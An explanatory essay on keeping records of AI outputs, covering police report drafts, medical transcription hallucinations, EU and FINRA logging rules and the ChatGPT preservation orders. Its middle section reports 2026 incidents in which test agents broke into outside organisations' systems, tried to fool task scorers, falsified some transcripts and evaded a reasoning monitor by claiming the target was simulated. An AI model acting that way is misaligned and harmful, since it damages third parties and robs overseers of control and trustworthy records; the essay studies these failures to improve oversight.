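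Two Arizona cases show that a notice of AI use helps little without the underlying records. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that in November 2026 a court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released a man suspected of drink-driving. The trooper's report included a notice that a program called Truleo had helped write it from the trooper's account. That account was not in the file, and Fenzel wrote that he could not tell which factual claims the AI had written. He therefore found no probable cause, the level of evidence needed to hold somebody.

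In the second case, police in Gilbert had used Draft One for a report on a domestic disturbance. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, mainly because the report did not describe an immediate threat. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns.

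Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office had sent police agencies a draft of a longer notice, in which the officer states that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. That would be an odd way to describe Draft One, which takes the facts in its reports from a recording. The court would also have to take the officer's word for it, whereas it could check the statement against the AI's first draft if that draft were kept.

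### Invented sentences in medical transcripts

AI medical scribes similarly record a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note for the clinician to review. A reviewer can find some mistakes, such as a missing medicine, by comparing the note with the transcript. But if the speech recognition software invented a sentence and the note repeats it, the two will agree. Only the audio, or somebody's memory of the conversation, can show that nobody said it.

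Koenecke and colleagues measured such inventions in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they transcribed more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts (roughly 130) contained whole phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% (in about 50 clips) were potentially harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

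*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke and colleagues found more of these errors in recordings with long pauses or little speech. The errors are therefore systematic, and grouping recordings by pause length is a useful way to look for them. Medical consultations also have pauses, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest. However, the 1% figure is a historical result for one model on short research clips, so it can't be used as an error rate for current medical scribes.

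Later researchers tested Whisper on audio without speech, which is easy to score because the correct transcript is empty. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often subtitle-style phrases or repeated acknowledgements. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same version on a different test set. They reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activations, but this made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate. The gap between 40.3% and 86.9% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the kind of background noise, so a clinic would need to test its own recordings.

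Comparing the transcript with a second model's transcript of the same audio can also help, since two models will seldom invent the same sentence by chance. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that developers have trained other models on Whisper's transcripts. Those models may have learned some of the same errors, so a matching transcript from one of them is not independent confirmation.

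Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings. A consultation can reveal a patient's illnesses, family problems and voice, and a stolen archive would expose all of that for thousands of people. Data-protection rules also generally discourage keeping personal data longer than necessary. But deleting the audio makes a disputed note harder to check. Suppose a patient discovers eight months later that her record says she had stopped taking her blood pressure tablets, and she is sure she never said so. Staff with only the transcript would probably conclude that she had forgotten, whereas with the audio they could settle the matter in a few minutes and then search other notes for the same fault.

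### Short retention and consented samples

A clinic could keep every recording for 30 days and use software to flag transcript text where the audio has no speech. A person would then listen to those few seconds and correct the note before the clinic deletes the recording. This would catch the kind of invented text that Aparin and colleagues studied, but not a false sentence in the middle of real speech. Thirty days would also be too short for a patient who complains after eight months, unless staff had already found the error.

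Axon keeps data for a much shorter period for a different purpose, which is to learn a department's preferred style. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, Draft One compares drafts with final reports, deletes its working copies within six hours, and keeps only rules that apply to more than 60% of the pairs. This threshold makes it unlikely that a name or a detail of one case will survive. It also prevents this method from finding most factual errors, because an invented threat in 1% of drafts would fall far below the threshold.

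A clinic could also ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings longer. If 1% of transcripts contained invented text, a random sample of 300 would include about 3, whereas a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none. Listening to 300 consultations of 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, so a clinic might do it once or twice a year and after each major software update.

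The clinic could use the sample to estimate how common the errors are, but not to settle a dispute about a consultation outside it. The sample might also miss the conversations that matter most, because patients who talk about addiction or abuse may be less willing to let the clinic keep a recording. These may also be the conversations with the longest pauses. The clinic could log the length of the pauses in every consultation before deleting the audio. Staff could then check whether the sample included enough consultations with long pauses and, if it did not, ask more of those patients for permission to keep the recording.

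## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 and when the records were read

When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026, the developers had kept most of the records, unlike police departments and clinics that delete theirs. Responses were delayed because nobody had read the records, or because the people who had read them did not stop the tests.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, left their closed test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations while trying to solve an exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Claude Mythos 5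 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

| Incident | Agents acted | Noticed first by | Developer understood | Those affected told | Action to understanding | Understanding to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents in training used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | 13 and 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public on 26 August | At most 105 days | Unknown |
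| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Less than a day |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 24 July | 27 July | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | August | Unknown, by 9 September | 6–8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public on 4 August | Unknown | Unknown |

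Hugging Face detected the July break-in through live monitoring. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching past records, which it began doing only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a dated list of events. Agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal software service since May, and staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in.

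| Date | What the records showed | Response | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent's first message asking others for a missing file | None known | 60 |
| 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access, which an internal team saw at about this time | None described | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 |
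| 5 July | An outage, after which staff found that agents had taken control of the service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July | 6 |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

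The alert of 27 June is the clearest example of a record that somebody read without effect. The on-call staff worked out that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. An audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose would have recorded the June decision, who made it and the evidence. Staff dealing with the July outage could have found that entry by searching for earlier incidents on the same service.

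Staff responded quickly in July, but they treated the problem as a security hole. They closed the weaknesses they had found and told the service's developer about the main one. About two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again. The shared cause of all these events was the agents' tendency to look for ways out, which closing one route did not change.

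### Each company had half of the evidence

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and a combination of these signals revealed the attack. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they first got in. It then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but they refused because the log looked like an attack. AI agents using an open model on the company's own machines did the analysis in hours instead of days.

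The log showed what the intruder had done but did not identify it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents' activity on its own systems and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

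The activity that triggered this alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI made the connection when it did only because its agents were still misbehaving six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI, but neither account gives the date when Hugging Face found the name.

Only OpenAI's transcripts could show why the agents had done it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report gives a similar explanation. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day, concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible, so a way to fool the scorer was more useful to them than a solution.

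### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The search covered 141,006 test runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. Staff saw suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

The transcripts of the earliest incident had existed for 12 to 16 weeks before anyone looked, and finding the incident then took about a day. Waiting for a complaint would not have helped, since Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

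In a letter, US Representative Casar's office criticises the three-month delay and says nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account of its monitoring supports much of this criticism. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A random sample is poorly suited to events this rare. If a company reviews a share q of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of k affected runs is

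1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Anthropic does not give its share. With six affected runs, a 1% sample would include at least one of them 6% of the time, and a 10% sample 47% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

### The incident outside the search

The first search missed the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because it did not include that transcript. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A more accurate scanner would still have missed the incident, because it would have read the same 141,006 runs.

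The prompts in all four incidents stated that Claude had no internet access, so searching for runs by their intended settings could not have revealed the problem. A field recording whether each run had actually connected to an outside address would have been more useful. Anthropic says that a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have helped prevent the incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Infosecurity Magazine dates the announcement to 9 September.

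The wider search makes it much less likely that a whole group of runs was left out, but it is weaker evidence that Claude recognised every serious case among the 9.2 million. Claude found all four known incidents. If those were a random sample of serious ones, this result would be compatible with a recall as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. They are not really a random sample, though, because Anthropic had found three of them with a similar search.

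The search also depended on long retention. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost those of the January incident and perhaps those of the earliest April incident.

### Reading 70,000 messages

METR's investigation shows how much work remains after a company finds an incident and hands over the records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged. About 700 of these agents had taken part in the attack.

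Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. At OpenAI's limit of 400 million tokens a minute, a model could process the same text in less than four minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read and reread it.

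The investigators could verify only part of the model's analyses, which came to well over a thousand pages. One analysis left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make a plainly deceptive act sound harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

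The choice of records mattered as much as it had in Anthropic's search. The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They later received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected because the agent had used the main message board. They then revised their report substantially. The transcripts did not include the times of actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them to work out which agent had influenced which. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

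To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be from about 84% to 95%. Other companies could run the same check wherever two systems separately record the same events. The retailer, for example, could pick 100 order lookups from its order database and see how many appear in the assistant's traces.

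Agents had also falsified what at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, showed about their actions. The alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but its scan missed several known cases, and a more skilful change would be harder to spot. A hash chain would not have revealed these alterations, because the entries were already false when they were logged. OpenAI says none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different runs or logs.

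### Trusting what the model wrote

Anthropic's first reading of its transcripts was too generous. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. To test those claims, staff restarted the models from points in the stored transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when staff made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so its original decision to stop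 may have been luck.

These experiments strongly support keeping full transcripts, because staff could not have restarted the models from the same points with only a summary. The January incident has not yet had the same detailed analysis.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

Staff could have found one warning sign at OpenAI without reading any transcripts. In all its attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

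(93 / 22) / (7 / 78) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of the unsolved tasks may just have been very difficult, but ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The agents that caused trouble in May also lacked files they needed. At Anthropic, two of the first three incidents began when Claude could not reach its intended target. Tasks that cannot be completed are therefore a useful group to check first, and a program can list the ones with no successes. Kirgis and colleagues began their search for faulty airline tasks in much the same way.

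Such a list would have shown OpenAI which tasks to repair or remove, and which runs to read if staff could read only a few. OpenAI could not have predicted from it that agents would break into another company. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved.

### New monitors

Both companies now use models to monitor their agents during training and testing. OpenAI aims to monitor every use in which a model has access to tools. Its monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot confirm that an alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

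OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had more warning in June, when they received an alert two weeks ahead and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor.

The rule will be hard to follow if there are many false alarms, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 runs. Staff would receive 200 false alerts and, at 30 minutes each, spend 100 hours checking them. They might start to dismiss alerts too easily. This has already happened at Anthropic, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the monitors that check its training tasks and left faulty tasks in use.

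Anthropic's new live monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The company tested several monitors on the old incidents.

| Monitor | Result on the earlier incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Filters for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
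| New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The last of these missed the most worrying case because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. METR's readers had a similar weakness when they adopted the agents' point of view. One possible remedy is a second monitor that sees only the actions and their results. Mythos 5 was much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed it the results from its own incident one at a time, without the earlier context. But a monitor without context would probably also raise more false alarms about legitimate work.

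A few known incidents are an easy test for Anthropic's monitors, because the company built the monitors after studying those incidents. Anthropic has also run automated monitors on recent internal tests whose outcome it did not know in advance. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own closed environment, but they found several environments where models had made use of wrong settings. None of these cases had led to a break-in, so this time staff could correct the settings before an outside organisation was harmed.

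## Legal duties to keep logs and legal limits on keeping them

Anthropic found its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. A company needs a legal justification in Europe to keep conversations with real customers for that long, but it can also break the law by deleting records too soon. The main European duty to keep logs comes from the EU's AI Act and covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts. The retailer's assistant would not be high-risk, so the Act would not require any record of the sofa answer.

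A tool that an employer uses to rank job applicants would be high-risk under the Act. The Act calls the tool's developer the "provider" and the employer the "deployer".

| Article | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12: record-keeping | Builds the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | |
| 13: instructions | Explains, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | |
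| 19 and 26: retention | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Does the same |
| 26 and 72: monitoring | Collects and analyses data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use | Monitors the system; if it may present a risk, informs the provider and the authority and stops using it |
| 73: serious incidents | Reports to the authority, usually within 15 days | Informs the provider immediately, then the authority |

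Companies must report a death within 10 days, and a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. All these periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they do not shorten the time it takes to detect one.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the record-keeping rule applies to Annex III systems, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. (An amendment has postponed the date of August 2026 that the Help Net Security article gives for Annex III.) Articles 72 and 73 concern the same high-risk systems, so in practice they start to matter on the same dates.

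The retention duty covers only logs under a company's control. If the screening tool runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have no logs and would have to ask the provider for them when an applicant complains.

### Whether the log must contain prompts and documents

Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The log for such a system must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not have to include inputs without a match, so reviewers can use the minimum log to find false matches but not people whom the system failed to recognise.

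For all other high-risk systems, the article states only what the logs are for. They must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that a company must use its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose to determine which data to log.

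Suppose the screening tool retrieves the employer's job criteria before it ranks each applicant, and the version it retrieves is outdated and still requires a driving licence. If the provider logs only the time, the tool's version, the applicant's number and the score, nobody could tell from the log that the criteria were out of date. The provider could argue that the log is enough to notice a fall in scores, but without the criteria it is a poor basis for identifying a risk.

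There is therefore a strong case for logging the identifier and version of each retrieved document, which take little space and usually reveal nothing about the applicant. There is less reason to store another copy of every application, since the employer already has the original. The case for logging intermediate steps falls between these two. If the model summarises an application and leaves out a qualification, the summary may be the only evidence of the mistake, but it also contains personal data.

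The Act's wording leaves providers some room to log less. Article 12 requires systems to "technically allow" automatic recording, and the retention articles cover the logs a system actually generates. A provider could build in full logging but ship the tool with most of it switched off, much as OpenTelemetry records message content only when users opt in. An authority might well object that such a log does not serve the three purposes, but the Act doesn't specify which fields would be enough.

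*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even full records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The proposed trail for NoteAssist has this gap because it does not record what clinicians do with a draft. It is unclear whether Article 12 requires companies to close the gap, since its wording refers to the functioning of the AI system.

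### What two draft standards would add

The European standard prEN 18229-1 and the international standard it builds on, ISO/IEC 24970, are meant to make Article 12 more concrete. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

Neither standard was final when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described them in June. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft. On 28 May, prEN 18229-1 had entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the text. CEN's page for the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If the work stays on schedule, providers of screening tools will have about six months to adapt before the law applies to them.

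The international draft comes closer to describing a full-context log. In its November 2025 version, published in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the sources of logged information can include exchanges between users and the system, communication between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data. For the retailer's assistant, these would be the conversation, the search and tool calls, and the returns page. But the draft presents these sources as options, and the company chooses which events to log based on its assessment of risk. It must explain and justify its choice in the technical documentation.

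The information the draft requires seems designed for software that fails visibly. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and component identifiers. But an answer based on an outdated page produces no error code. Under the draft, user requests and their outcomes can also trigger entries, so an ordinary question can be logged, but the entry does not necessarily contain the full text.

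The European draft has a similar limitation. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A screening tool that applies an outdated criterion as designed could pass this test. The provider's monitoring duties go further because they concern how well the tool performs.

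Under another, more helpful definition in the European draft, an event can be an expected change that does not happen. If the employer revises its criteria every January and there is no new version in February, that would count as an event, and a program could report it before anyone reads any rankings.

### An error found after eight months

Suppose an employer's screening tool starts using the outdated licence rule on 1 March 2028 and wrongly rejects 50 applicants a month. On 1 November, eight months later, a rejected applicant proves that the job needs no licence. The employer keeps each log for exactly six months, so its oldest records are from 1 May.

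| How long the error lasted | Applicants wrongly rejected | Still in the log | Already deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until its discovery (8 months) | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 months, until an unrelated update | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 months, until an unrelated update | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If an error lasts L months, and somebody discovers it D months after it began, a log with a retention period of R months still contains this share of the affected cases:

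(L − (D − R)) / L.

The share is zero if the result is negative, and it can't exceed one. A longer retention period helps most with short errors, which a look-back search is also most likely to miss entirely.

Even in the first row, the employer has lost every record from before 1 March. It can see that applicants without a licence scored badly from May to October, but it can't compare them with similar applicants in February. This makes it harder to show that the error began on a particular day, or what changed that day.

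Six months is only a minimum, and the Act requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose. An employer that knows applicants often complain after a year would have a good argument for keeping the logs longer. Where harm is irreversible, the European draft standard would require retention until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. That suits error detection much better than a fixed period does. But the company has to choose the period before it knows which errors will occur, and it may not be obvious whether a lost job opportunity counts as irreversible. California's SB 524 avoids this problem for police reports by requiring the first draft to be kept as long as the report.

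### What data-protection law limits

The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other EU law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both high-risk and ordinary systems, including the retailer's assistant. Three of its principles matter most for logs.

| Principle | What it requires | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
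| Purpose limitation | Collect personal data for specified purposes, and do not use it in ways incompatible with them | Logs kept to correct wrong answers are not automatically available for advertising |
| Data minimisation | Use only data that is necessary for the purpose | A check of the returns page does not need the customer's home address |
| Storage limitation | Do not keep people identifiable for longer than the purpose requires | The company needs a reason for each retention period, and "it might be useful" is a weak one |

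A look-back search can satisfy all three. The retailer could tell customers that it keeps records of their conversations for a year to find mistakes and notify the people affected. It would then have to show that a year is reasonable, for example because customers usually complain within ten months. This is easier for a company that has measured how long it takes to detect errors than for one that simply picks a period.

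A legal duty can justify keeping personal data, but Article 12 is vague, and the AI Act does not mention prompts or retrieved text. The employer therefore can't justify storing every application twice just by citing the Act. It has to explain why its monitoring would fail without the extra copy.

If a company replaces names with codes, the GDPR still applies to the data as long as somebody can link the codes to people. It stops applying only when the data are anonymous, and the retailer can't use an anonymous log to find out whom to write to. People can also ask a company to erase their data in some circumstances. A company that keeps a tamper-evident log can still erase the data if it stores the text outside the hash chain and deletes it there.

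### The orders on ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit can override a company's normal deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The court later combined the case with others, for a total of 16 according to National Law Review (2026). The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

| Date | Step | Records concerned |
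|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete | New deletions from that day, including conversations that users delete |
| 26 June 2025 | District Judge Sidney Stein rejects OpenAI's objection | The same |
| 26 September 2025 | The general duty to preserve new logs ends, as Wang confirms on 9 October | OpenAI keeps the logs it has already set aside |
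| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over a sample | 20 million de-identified conversations |
| 2 December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider | The same |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds the order | The same |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over more logs | 88 million conversations |
| 9 July 2026 | The news organisations ask for sanctions | Logs that OpenAI allegedly failed to preserve |

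OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the preservation order made it break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. Wang was concerned that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might hear of the lawsuit and delete the conversation. She had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise such data, and was not satisfied with its answer.

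Her concern also applies to the search for systematic errors. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) contain a certain fault. If users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others, the fault appears in 0.056% of the remaining conversations. People may be especially likely to delete embarrassing conversations, such as those about medical problems, so a company that studies only what is left could underestimate errors on such subjects.

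The preserved logs were of little use for detecting errors at the time, because OpenAI said it would store them separately and let only a small legal and security team see them.

### Why the court wanted the whole sample

The 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The order did not affect business, education or API customers. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this offer and that Stein upheld her decision.

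The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* explains that the full sample was relevant both to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. Ordinary users' conversations would show whether ChatGPT also reproduced articles without the unusual prompts the Times may have used. OpenAI's search would have found examples, but it would not have given a reliable rate of reproduction, because it could miss articles that ChatGPT reproduced without naming the newspaper. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations should appear about 20 times in a complete random sample of 20 million.

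Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, given that it would de-identify the logs and a protective order limited their use. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) says she repeated this finding in December because OpenAI had offered no new facts. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein agreeing that she had adequately balanced privacy against relevance.

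OpenAI's worry was still reasonable, because de-identification software makes mistakes. If each of the 20 million conversations contained one name and the software removed 99% of them, 200,000 names would remain. The protective order reduces the harm from those names, but only if everyone with access obeys it and keeps the data secure.

The 88 million conversations ordered in March predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs could make the earlier problem look smaller than it was. The retailer's logs could mislead in the same way if it kept only answers written after it corrected the returns page.

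*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered. The records existed, but somebody also had to know where they were, as with the test runs that Anthropic's first search overlooked.

The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) accuses OpenAI of violating court orders and failing to preserve logs. The plaintiffs want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use of their articles. These are one side's allegations, but they illustrate how deleting logs during a lawsuit may lead a court to limit what a company can prove with the logs it kept.

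### What each way of keeping less costs

Companies can reduce the privacy risk without deleting everything at once. One way is a zero-retention contract, under which the provider of a model agrees not to store the customer's prompts and the model's answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI's preservation order did not cover API customers with such contracts, since there was nothing to preserve. The retailer could still keep its own log, and without one nobody could look up the sofa answer.

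The provider also loses the chance to find an error that recurs across many customers. One shop might see three strange answers a month and ignore them, while the provider could have seen the same fault at 500 shops. The provider may still find faults that leave traces outside the text, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025, but an answer that gives the wrong return period leaves no such trace.

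The table shows what the retailer could do if the sofa customer complained after eight months.

| Measure | Still possible | Lost or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention at the provider | Search the retailer's own log, if it has one | The provider cannot look for the same error elsewhere |
| Redaction of names, dates and order numbers | Count wrong answers for each version of the page | Check whether this customer was within 60 days; write to her |
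| Restricted access | Everything, after approval | Staff need more time, as Anthropic's engineers did in 2025 |
| Tiered deletion | List everyone whose answer relied on the March page | Find out which of those answers were wrong |

Redacted logs are more useful for finding errors if the software replaces personal details instead of just deleting them. If it replaces a delivery date with "delivered 35 days ago", staff can still check the return period. If it gives each customer a consistent code, staff can see that two conversations came from the same customer. The retailer could keep the list that links codes to customers in a separate system, and allow its use only when staff have confirmed an error and need to contact the people affected.

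Tiered deletion removes the most sensitive parts of a record first. The retailer might delete the full text after 30 days and keep the page version, model version and customer code for two years. At the rates in the first section's example, 17,500 answers would use the outdated page over eight months (about 35 weeks), and 5,250 of them would be wrong. With only the page version and customer code, the retailer would have to write to all 17,500 customers, which is inconvenient but much better than being unable to write to any of them.

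Keeping the text for only 30 days would be risky for the screening tool, because the AI Act's six-month minimum probably applies if the text is part of the log that the tool generates. Any schedule also needs an exception for lawsuits, so that staff can stop the deletion of relevant records.

I expect tiered deletion to lose the least for most companies, because the fields needed to find a group of affected cases are usually less sensitive than the text. This depends on choosing the right fields in advance, and the international draft standard acknowledges that developers often cannot know what is important to log until a system is running. A sample of full records, kept with consent as suggested for clinics, would give some protection against choosing the wrong fields.

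### FINRA's more specific guidance

Guidance for US brokers identifies the records to keep more directly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, with a new section on generative AI. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says FINRA's guidance is much more specific about monitoring than the previous year's. The guidance describes keeping prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting, tracking which model version was used, and having people review the results.

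| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FINRA's 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once the rules apply | No new rules |
| Prompts and outputs | Not named | Named |
| Model version | Not named | Named |
| Retention | At least six months | Depends on existing record-keeping rules |
| Use of the logs | Providers must analyse performance data, and deployers must monitor the system | Firms review prompts and outputs over time |

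FINRA's guidance creates no new duty, but firms have a reason to follow it because GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI* notes that FINRA's examinations in 2026 will look at how firms manage AI. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) points out that the older rules can also apply to what a chatbot writes. Brokers generally have to keep their business communications for at least three years, which would cover an error found after eight months.

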